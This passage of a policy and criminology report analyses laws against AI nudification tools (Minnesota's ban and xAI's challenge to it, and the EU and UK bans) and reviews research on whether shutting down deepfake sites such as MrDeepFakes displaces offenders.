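The next dispute is whether the law restricts speech because of its content, which determines how strictly a court will examine it. American courts apply "strict scrutiny" to laws that do, and uphold them only if they are the least restrictive way to achieve a compelling aim. Other laws that restrict speech face an easier test, under which they must not burden much more speech than necessary. Minnesota says it regulates a feature of software, while xAI says the law depends on what a picture shows. xAI has a point, because nobody can tell whether a company has broken the law without looking at the picture. The state replies that the Supreme Court has treated some laws as content-neutral even though officials had to read the message to apply them.

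xAI's best examples concern how much the law covers. It has no exceptions for consent, journalism, art or medicine. Minnesota's definition of intimate parts includes the breast, buttocks, groin and inner thigh, so xAI says the ban extends to body parts that people routinely show in public. It gives the example of a male politician whom a satirist turns into a shirtless strongman.

The state's lawyers reply that the law covers software that strips someone to a Speedo because that person, unlike someone who poses in one, has not chosen to be seen that way. On this reading, the ban applies to many of the bikini pictures that Grok made in January, which a ban on nudity alone would miss. That breadth also makes the law harder to defend in court.

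Minnesota argues that people can still make the picture of the politician in a program such as Photoshop, and that parody is exempt anyway because the law covers only pictures that a reasonable person would believe are real. The second argument is doubtful because a realistic shirtless picture can be satire when viewers know from the context that it is fake, even though the chest looks like his. The first argument is better, and it also applies to consenting adults, who can take a nude photograph instead of generating one.

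Because xAI is challenging the whole law, it must show that the law forbids a substantial amount of protected speech relative to what the state may lawfully ban. Minnesota points out that xAI gave no figures for protected images but did give figures for abuse. xAI said that in 2026 alone it had suspended 50,000 accounts and sent more than 70,000 reports to NCMEC, and that its reports had led to 244 arrests. These are the only figures in the argument, but they don't show how many of Grok's images were abusive, because a company that looks harder for abuse also reports more.

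xAI also says that the Take It Down Act and Minnesota's own law against sharing deepfakes already address the problem. The state answers that those laws apply only after someone has found a deepfake, and that more than half of victims don't know who made it. It adds that the harm begins when the software creates the picture, even if only the user sees it.

Minnesota's hardest task is probably to justify its law over a ban that excuses companies with reasonable safeguards. Such a ban would also act before the picture exists, while putting less pressure on companies to block lawful edits. The state could answer that "reasonable" safeguards still let pictures through, and Grok's record after January would support that. But under strict scrutiny the state would have to show that the milder ban works less well, and there is no evidence on that yet. In its brief, the state answers the complaint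 about strict liability mainly by arguing that xAI already knew how much abuse there was. That is a good argument against xAI, but a weak one for punishing a company that didn't know.

The Justice Department gave xAI some support in a statement filed on 18 August. It argued that Minnesota's law goes further than federal law and warned that heavy state rules could slow the AI industry (Constantin, 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*). The department took no side on whether the judge should block the law.

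### The European and British bans

The EU added its prohibition to the AI Act, and it took effect on 2 December 2026. Companies may not put an AI system on the EU market if its purpose is to make sexual deepfakes or child abuse material, or if it can make them and lacks reasonable safeguards against doing so. They also may not use an AI system to make such material.

The first part covers the dedicated nudify services. The second matters more for general-purpose generators such as Grok, because a company can't avoid it by saying its product isn't meant for nudification. People will disagree about what counts as "reasonable", since a filter that stops 95% of requests might be reasonable for a small company and inadequate for one with a hundred million users. The regulation's examples of safeguards, such as refusal training and content filters, help a regulator spot a company that has done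 nothing, but they are less useful for deciding whether a company has done enough.

The third part probably doesn't apply to a teenager who nudifies a classmate at home, because the AI Act's duties for users exclude purely personal activity, leaving such cases to national criminal law. The ban applies to AI systems, so someone who publishes only a model's files may also fall outside it, just as they may fall outside the duty to mark images.

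The ban has been in force for only a few days, so nobody can have measured its effect yet. Large companies have strong reasons to comply, because the maximum fine is more than twice the one for failing to mark AI images. Anonymous operators outside Europe have little reason to, because a fine is hard to collect from a site whose owner nobody can identify. Rijsbosch and colleagues had trouble finding EU addresses even for ordinary image generators. The ban may affect anonymous sites mostly through their suppliers, since a payment company or app store will find it easier to drop a customer whose product is plainly illegal.

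The British government announced in December 2025 that it would make it a crime to create or supply nudification tools. In January 2026, while Grok's pictures were spreading, it said it would do this through the Crime and Policing Bill, then before Parliament. England and Wales already punish people who make sexual deepfakes of adults, and the new offence would extend liability to businesses that profit from those images. Unlike Minnesota's law, it would carry criminal penalties, which might deter operators living in Britain but would do little to deter those abroad.

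### Actions against X and xAI

X and xAI have faced action from more regulators than any nudify site, although nudification is a small part of what they do. Ofcom opened a formal investigation of X on 12 January 2026, and the European Commission opened its own later that month. Canada's Privacy Commissioner and two US state attorneys general have since acted against the companies.

Victims are also suing. The Minnesota memorandum lists a class action by five children whose photographs users allegedly turned into abuse images with Grok, two cases brought by Arkansas families, and a suit by a British Labour MP over fake images of her. According to the memorandum, SpaceX, now xAI's parent company, has set aside over half a billion dollars for possible losses from these and other claims. The share that relates to sexual images is unclear, but the total is far more than any regulator has yet fined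 the companies over such images.

The only large measured change is the fall in sexualised Grok images on X itself by mid-January. Most of that fall had happened by a day or two after Ofcom opened its investigation. But regulators had already been demanding explanations and two countries had blocked Grok, so outside pressure probably contributed. It worked quickly because X and xAI are large, identifiable companies with advertisers, investors and offices in the countries concerned.

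## Displacement and offender adaptation

When sexualised Grok images became rarer on X, some of the people who had requested them may have stopped, and others may have moved to the Grok app or a nudify site. Criminologists have studied this kind of displacement for decades, mostly in burglary, theft and street drug dealing, and they usually find that some blocked offenders move elsewhere and others give up.

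### Kinds of displacement

Suppose a man wants a fake nude of a colleague and his usual tool refuses to make one. Criminologists distinguish six kinds of displacement that could follow:

- Spatial: he goes to another site.
- Tactical: he changes his method, for example by learning to run a downloadable model.
- Temporal: he waits until the tool's filter gets weaker.
- Target: he picks a different woman, perhaps one with more photographs online.
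- Offence: he harasses the colleague in some other way, such as by sending threats.
- Perpetrator: he gives up, but someone else takes his place. This matters most for sellers, because a competitor can take over a closed service's customers.

Spatial and tactical displacement overlap online, since a nudify site is both a place and a tool. Displacement can leave the victim better off. An offender who ends up with a crude montage on his own computer instead of a realistic video on a public site has still wronged her, but far fewer people will see the montage.

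The opposite of displacement is diffusion of benefits, in which offending also falls where nobody applied the measure. Offenders may avoid neighbouring streets because they don't know how far a police operation extends, or they may decide that the crime has become too much trouble everywhere. Online, someone who reads about an arrest might stop using a site that investigators weren't watching.

### Why displacement is usually partial

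Rational-choice theory assumes that offenders weigh the reward of a crime against its risk and effort, even if they do so hastily and with little information. Blocking the easiest route makes the crime harder or riskier without changing what offenders want. People for whom the crime was barely worth the trouble give up, and the rest accept the added effort or risk.

Suppose 100 people differ in how much they want a fake nude of someone, spread evenly from 0 to 10, and the easiest tool has a burden of 1 on the same scale, counting time, money and risk. The 90 people whose desire exceeds that burden will use it. If that tool closes and the next easiest has a burden of 4, 60 of them will switch and 30 will stop. If the next easiest has a burden of only 1.5, 85 will switch and five will stop. Displacement is complete only if there is an equally easy substitute or every offender wants the image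 badly enough to accept the greater burden.

When Bennett and Wright interviewed burglars for a 1984 study, 43% said they would look for another opportunity if something stopped them. Some saw being stopped as a sign of bad luck and gave up for the day. Offenders prefer places, targets and methods they know, because unfamiliar ones involve more effort and risk.

Theories that attribute crime to a lasting disposition in the offender predict much more displacement, because a blocked offender would keep trying until he succeeded. The criminologist Nick Tilley replies that if someone removed all existing security measures, crime would surely rise, so adding such measures must be able to reduce it.

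The theory doesn't establish how much displacement to expect with sexual deepfakes. A user can reach another site in seconds, whereas a burglar has to learn a new neighbourhood. But the user still has to find the site, trust it with his card details and perhaps learn new software. Displacement depends on how good the next tool is and how easily he can find it, so banning one tool may achieve little while hundreds of others are available.

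### What reviews of ordinary crime found

The best-known review, by Guerette and Bowers (2009), covered 102 evaluations of situational crime prevention, meaning measures that make a crime harder, riskier or less rewarding. According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *The Evidence on Displacement*, the evaluators checked for displacement or diffusion 572 times and found signs of displacement in 26% of these checks and signs of diffusion in 27%.

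| Kind | Checks | Signs of displacement | Signs of diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 272 | 23% | 37% |
| Offence | 140 | 26% | 16% |
| Target | 80 | 33% | 24% |
| Tactical | 49 | 22% | 12% |
| Temporal | 31 | 36% | 16% |

Diffusion is as common as displacement in the two often-quoted totals only because spatial checks make up nearly half of the table. Without them, displacement appears in 28% of checks and diffusion in 17%. Someone who switches from a chatbot to a downloadable model is changing tactics, and evaluators had checked for tactical displacement only 49 times.

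The percentages also don't measure how large these effects were. According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Appendix A*, two reviewers recorded only whether the evidence in each check was "consistent with" displacement or diffusion. In the 13 studies for which Guerette and Bowers could calculate sizes, when crime moved to nearby areas, the increase tended to be smaller than the reduction in the target area, so the measures still helped overall.

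Later reviews pooled effect sizes from several studies. Bowers and colleagues (2011) used data from 16 evaluations of police operations in small areas, and Braga and colleagues (2012) used 13 evaluations of hot-spot policing. Johnson and colleagues (2012) updated the review of situational measures. All three found that benefits were at least as likely to spread to the surrounding area as crime was to move there.

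These results apply only loosely to the internet. Most evaluators looked at the streets next to the target area over a short period and rarely asked offenders what they had done instead. An offender who moved across the city or switched to online fraud would not appear in the data, so the reviews probably undercount displacement.

### The weighted displacement quotient

Researchers need a way to compare the crime that a measure prevented with the crime that it moved. Bowers and Johnson proposed a simple one in 2003, the weighted displacement quotient, which Cahill (2011), in *Using the Weighted Displacement Quotient To Explore Crime Displacement From Public Housing*, applied to rebuilt housing estates in Milwaukee and Washington. It uses crime counts from three areas: the target area (A), a nearby area to which crime might move (B) and an unaffected control area (C). With 0 for the period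 before the measure and 1 for the period after, the formula is

WDQ = (B₁/C₁ − B₀/C₀) / (A₁/C₁ − A₀/C₀)

The quotient's denominator shows how far crime in the target area fell relative to the control area, and its numerator shows the same for the nearby area. If the measure worked, a negative quotient means displacement and a positive one means diffusion. A quotient between 0 and −1 means the measure prevented more crime than it displaced, while one below −1 means it displaced more than it prevented.

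Here is an invented example:

| Area | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Target (A) | 200 | 100 |
| Nearby (B) | 100 | 92 |
| Control (C) | 500 | 400 |

For the nearby area, 92/400 − 100/500 is 0.03. For the target area, 100/400 − 200/500 is −0.15. The quotient is 0.03/−0.15, or −0.2, so a fifth of the prevented crime moved. This is hard to see in the raw numbers because crime in the nearby area fell by 8%, but crime in the control area fell by 20%. If both areas had followed the control area, the nearby area would have had 80 crimes instead of 92, and the target area 160 instead of 100. The measure therefore prevented 60 crimes in the target area, and 12 of them moved to the nearby area.

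The quotient is only descriptive, as Cahill stresses, because it has no margin of error. With counts of about 100, chance alone would produce an excess of 12 or more in the nearby area about one time in five if crimes happen independently of one another.

This method is even harder to use for websites. Cahill looked for displaced crime in rings 1,000 and 2,000 feet from each estate, but a website has no surrounding area to check. A blocked user could go to any of hundreds of services, or to a program on his own computer whose use nobody can count. Researchers therefore have to guess where people went, and they can miss displacement by looking in the wrong place.

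### What happened after other online takedowns

Paid denial-of-service sites are a useful comparison with nudify sites. For a few dollars a month, they flood a target's internet connection with traffic until it stops working. Customers need no skill, many wrongly think the service is legal, and the police believe most of them are minors. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) examines what happened after the FBI seized 49 web addresses in December 2022, which took about half of these services offline.

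More than half of the seized sites returned, typically within a day, but they had 80% to 90% fewer visitors, presumably because customers didn't know the new addresses or no longer trusted the sites. Attacks worldwide fell by 20% to 40% for at most about six weeks. The police seized 13 more addresses the following May. Those sites all came back, typically within two days, and the number of attacks barely changed. Since the returned sites stayed much less popular while attacks recovered, many customers probably went to services that the police hadn't seized.

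A much cheaper measure seems to have worked longer. From December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency bought search advertisements telling people who searched for these services that such attacks were illegal. Attacks on British targets stopped growing while attacks on other countries kept rising. The campaign cost a few thousand pounds, but its effect disappeared soon after it ended.

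In August 2022 a member of Kiwi Farms, a forum notorious for organised harassment, made a false report that sent armed Canadian police to a trans activist's home. She then campaigned for technology companies to drop the forum. Cloudflare, which protected it from attacks, did so on 3 September, and other suppliers followed. The forum went completely offline twice, for about a week each time. *No Easy Way Out* (Vu, Hutchings and Anderson, 2023) found that posts, active users and traffic then settled at about half their earlier level. About 87% of casual members left, but half of the core members stayed. Discussion moved to Telegram during the outages and returned when the forum did, with no significant move to its main rival.

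Vu, Hutchings and Anderson see this as evidence that such campaigns are unlikely to work unless someone arrests or otherwise stops the people who run the site. That seems too pessimistic if the aim is to reduce harassment rather than to close the forum, because halving its activity is a large effect. However, post counts can't show how much harassment the remaining core members were responsible for, or what the people who left did next.

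Other cases look more like straightforward displacement. When the FBI closed the drug market Silk Road, its trade spread across several smaller markets. When police closed AlphaBay, another drug market, many of its users moved to Hansa, which Dutch police were secretly running. Displacement can help investigators who know where people are likely to go.

In 2018 two large American sites for sex advertisements stopped operating two weeks after Congress passed FOSTA and SESTA, laws that made platforms liable for helping sex traffickers. A later study by Zeng, Danaher and Smith, summarised in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), found no apparent effect on prostitution arrests or violence against women, and found that advertisements and visits on foreign sites rose significantly within months. But people who sell sex or drugs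 depend on the income, so they have a much stronger reason to move to another site than someone who makes a fake nude out of curiosity.

### From Reddit's ban to the closure of MrDeepFakes

Reddit removed its forum for sexual deepfakes in February 2018, and a replacement, MrDeepFakes, had its first posts eight days later. *Studying the Online Deepfake Community* (Timmerman, Mehta and colleagues, 2023) reports that the new site's forum averaged 724.5 posts a month from January 2020 to August 2021, about 9.5% of the Reddit forum's peak. More than 90% of the people who posted on either forum wrote ten posts or fewer.

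Most participants therefore seem not to have followed, at least at first. The comparison exaggerates the drop, though, because the Reddit peak came during a burst of press attention, and the later figure excludes the videos on MrDeepFakes and discussion on services such as Telegram. Those who did move built a site that Reddit could not ban. Timmerman and colleagues call this a cautionary tale, because Reddit had removed the technical help along with the sexual videos, and MrDeepFakes became the place to get both.

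MrDeepFakes grew rapidly after 2021. Han, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing the MrDeepFakes Sexual Deepfake Marketplace*, found 42,986 videos there in November 2023, with more than 1.5 billion views. Of the site's 1,880 uploaders, 657 had posted over 95% of the videos. Customers could also commission videos from sellers, who asked $87.50 on average.

The rules allowed only videos of celebrities, but Han and colleagues checked 1,942 of the people shown most often and found that 271 had too small a following to qualify. Two users had posted more than 300 videos of 38 little-known newscasters from Guatemala. One customer asked for a video of someone he described as his partner, supplied a few photographs and later thanked the seller for the video.

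MrDeepFakes closed on 5 May 2025, a week after the House of Representatives passed the Take It Down Act. NPR's *Major deepfake porn site shuts down* (2025) reports that its operators had lost a service provider and their data, and that they announced, "We will not be relaunching". The vote may have prompted the provider to leave, but nobody has confirmed this. After Reddit's ban, the site's founders had been free to start again within days. This time the operators had also lost their collection, so they would have had much more to rebuild.

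### Activity on three other sites

Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro tested whether the vote and the closure reduced the posting of sexual deepfakes elsewhere. They counted weekly activity on three sites from November 2024 to September 2025, which gave them 23 weeks after the vote. They withheld the names of two sites so as not to send them visitors:

- Website A is a large forum with a section for sexual deepfakes. Most threads concern one person, and the rules require that person to be an adult and fairly well known.
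- Website B is a picture site where users label their own uploads, for example as "AI-generated", "Fakes" or "Celebrities".
- 4chan has a board where people ask for sexual material. The researchers read the opening posts of 1,000 threads and classed 86.1% as requests for sexual deepfakes. Most seemed to concern private people, such as girlfriends, colleagues and classmates.

The researchers built a synthetic control for each deepfake section to estimate how much activity it would have had without the two events. The control is a weighted average of the site's other pornographic sections. They chose weights that were never negative, added up to 1, and made the average follow the deepfake section as closely as possible before the vote. The same weighted average after the vote is the estimate. A simple comparison of activity before and after the vote would be misleading, because everything on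 a site might be growing.

Suppose the deepfake section had 100 posts a week before the vote, and two other sections had 60 and 140. Weighting those two at one half each gives a synthetic control of 100. If they later have 66 and 154 posts, the synthetic control rises to 110, and a deepfake section with 150 posts would be 40 above it.

To test whether such a gap could be due to chance, the researchers ran a placebo test, repeating the calculation for each of the other sections as if the vote had affected that section instead. For each section, they divided the average squared gap after the vote by the average squared gap before it. A high ratio means that the section followed its synthetic control much more closely before the vote than after it. If the deepfake section has the highest ratio of the 27 sections, the p-value is 1/27, or 0.037.

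| What they counted | Average weekly gap | Rank in placebo test | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Website A, deepfake posts | +737 | 1 of 27 | 0.037 |
| Website A, newly active contributors | +111 | 1 of 27 | 0.037 |
| Website B, posts labelled AI-generated | +103 | 1 of 51 | 0.020 |
| Website B, newly active contributors of such posts | +11 | 1 of 56 | 0.018 |
| Website B, posts labelled as fakes | +17 | 23 of 43 | 0.535 |
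| Website B, posts labelled as celebrities | −65 | 8 of 48 | 0.167 |
| 4chan, posts on the request board | +3,294 | 1 of 10 | 0.100 |

A newly active contributor is someone who had posted nothing in the previous two months. The gap in posts on Website A was about half of that section's average weekly total over the study period, compared with about a third on 4chan and a ninth for AI-generated posts on Website B. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro conclude that the events mostly moved activity between platforms instead of reducing it.

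### Whether the rise was displacement

The rise on Website A looks too big for relocation alone to explain. According to the study, MrDeepFakes had 48,734 posts by late 2023, or about 160 a week since it opened. Even if every uploader had moved to Website A and kept posting at that rate, they would account for less than a quarter of the 737 extra posts a week. The 111 extra newly active contributors a week also add up to about 2,560 over 23 weeks, more than the number of people who had ever uploaded a video to MrDeepFakes by late 2023. That total may count some people twice if they stopped for two months and came back.

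However, the lifetime average understates how busy MrDeepFakes was when it closed. If half of its posts had come in the last of those years, it would have been receiving about 470 a week by late 2023, and perhaps more by 2025. The posts also aren't equivalent, because a video on MrDeepFakes might have taken days to make, while a post on Website A could be a single picture or a link. Former uploaders might therefore post more often there, and former viewers might start posting.

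Timing is a bigger problem for the displacement explanation. Activity on Website A began to diverge from its synthetic control in mid-March, about seven weeks before MrDeepFakes closed. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro repeated the analysis with a starting date of 16 March, the British deadline for platforms to assess their risks. The average gap hardly changed (763 posts), but the ratio in the placebo test rose from 79 to 635. They take this as a sign that the result is robust. It also suggests that the break came before either of the American events. People may have moved early because they expected the law, but something unrelated could also have caused the rise.

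The most obvious alternative explanation is that deepfakes were becoming more common anyway. Tools were getting easier to use, which would make a deepfake section grow faster than sections for ordinary pornography whatever Congress did. A synthetic control built from ordinary pornography sections can't account for this if the growth sped up after the period used to choose the weights. Nearly three quarters of all posts ever made in Website A's deepfake section date from the study period, so the section was either fairly new or already growing very fast.

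Other marketplaces were expanding too. *From Underground to Mainstream Marketplaces* identified 593 offers of sexual AI services on the freelance site Fiverr and found that 74.9% of the sellers had joined in 2025. Some may have come from MrDeepFakes. But if Fiverr regularly removes such sellers, most of those remaining would be new even without displacement.

The other two sites provide weaker evidence. Only ten of 4chan's boards were suitable for the placebo test, so the lowest p-value the test could produce was 0.10. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro therefore mark that result as significant, but it is still weak because chance would produce it one time in ten. 4chan had also been offline from 14 to 25 April, just before the vote, so the measured change overlaps with the site's recovery.

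The 3,294 extra posts on 4chan include replies. Threads on the board averaged nearly 12 posts, so if the extra posts followed that pattern, they amount to about 280 extra threads a week, perhaps 240 of them requests for a sexual deepfake. That would still be a serious increase, since most of the people targeted in these requests seem to be private individuals.

On Website B, the "AI-generated" label can also cover invented people, who aren't victims of sexual deepfakes. Posts labelled as celebrities fell while those labelled AI-generated rose, but the site has no clear rules for labels. Some uploaders may have stopped using the celebrity label because it might attract attention.

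The comparison sections may have changed as well. Some of them share leaked private material, and the Take It Down Act also covers real intimate images. If the law reduced activity there, the synthetic control would be too low and the gap for deepfakes too large. If former MrDeepFakes users posted in the comparison sections, the error could go the other way. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's general rule is that the measure under test must not influence the control group.

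The study can't separate the effect of the vote from that of the closure. A new law might deter people, while the closure of a popular site should push its users elsewhere. If the closure added 1,000 posts a week to Website A and the law prevented 263, the gap would be the same 737. The result therefore doesn't rule out that the law deterred some people.

The study also could not test most of the law. The criminal part took effect three weeks after the vote, but the platforms' removal duty began only a year after that. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro found no evidence of removals on these sites, which is unsurprising because the duty had not yet begun. Authorities seized deepfake sites in June 2026, also after the study ended.

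A vote in Congress and the closure of MrDeepFakes, the best-known site, did not visibly reduce activity on three other large sites over the following five months. The study can't show whether total activity rose or fell, because it lacks weekly figures for MrDeepFakes and did not count private groups. It also measured posts rather than views. The closure may have reduced viewing even if as many people kept posting, because MrDeepFakes had given a huge audience one searchable collection.

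### Which offenders would adapt

According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, whether an offender moves depends largely on motivation, familiarity and opportunity. Career criminals and people who want money tend to look for another way to offend. Opportunists are more likely to stop, as are people acting on emotion once their situation changes.

Committed forum members fit the first description. The few hundred people who supplied nearly all the videos on MrDeepFakes had skills, equipment and reputations, and some had paying customers. They could take all of these to another site, except perhaps their reputations. Half of Kiwi Farms' core members stayed through weeks of disruption. A small group of repeat requesters accounted for more than half of the confirmed cases on Grok. For people like these, arrests probably matter more than blocked tools.

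A person with a grudge may also be hard to stop, although he isn't a career offender. Someone who wants to humiliate an ex-partner won't switch to another target, but he may well switch to another method. Blocking the image could still reduce the harm to her, because a spiteful message is easier to ignore than a fake nude sent to her colleagues.

Schoolchildren and other casual users seem more likely to stop, but the evidence is indirect. Most casual members of Kiwi Farms left, and few casual participants seem to have followed the deepfakes forum when it left Reddit. Denial-of-service sites are the closest comparison, since police believe their customers are mostly minors. Search advertisements apparently reduced demand for those sites, but customers returned to the market within weeks of a takedown.

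Even casual users will stop only if finding another tool takes real effort. App stores still offered many nudify apps in October 2026, and apps that disappear can return under new names. A teenager who loses one app can find another on the same results page with hardly any extra effort. Making all such tools harder to find through search engines, app stores and advertising should therefore affect casual users more than closing any single tool. It would have little effect on committed users, who already know where to go.

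Counts of posts on specialist forums mainly reflect the behaviour of committed users, so they can hide a fall in the number of victims. Suppose 900 casual users each make one image of one person, 100 committed users each make 50 images spread over five people, and no two users target the same person. A measure stops 70% of the casual users and 10% of the committed ones. Images fall from 5,900 to 4,770, or 19%, while victims fall from 1,400 to 720, or 49%.

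Removing an app may not stop casual users, because they can ask for images on 4chan's request board instead. They need no skill there, since other people make the images, and most requests target private individuals. If casual users move to the board, many of their victims won't be spared, and strangers will also see the images.

No study appears to have followed casual users after a tool refused their requests or shut down. Thorn's survey included only 24 people who had made synthetic intimate imagery, far too few to show what blocked users do next. Larger surveys of offenders could ask whether a tool had ever refused their requests, and whether they then tried another tool, asked someone else to make the image or gave up.
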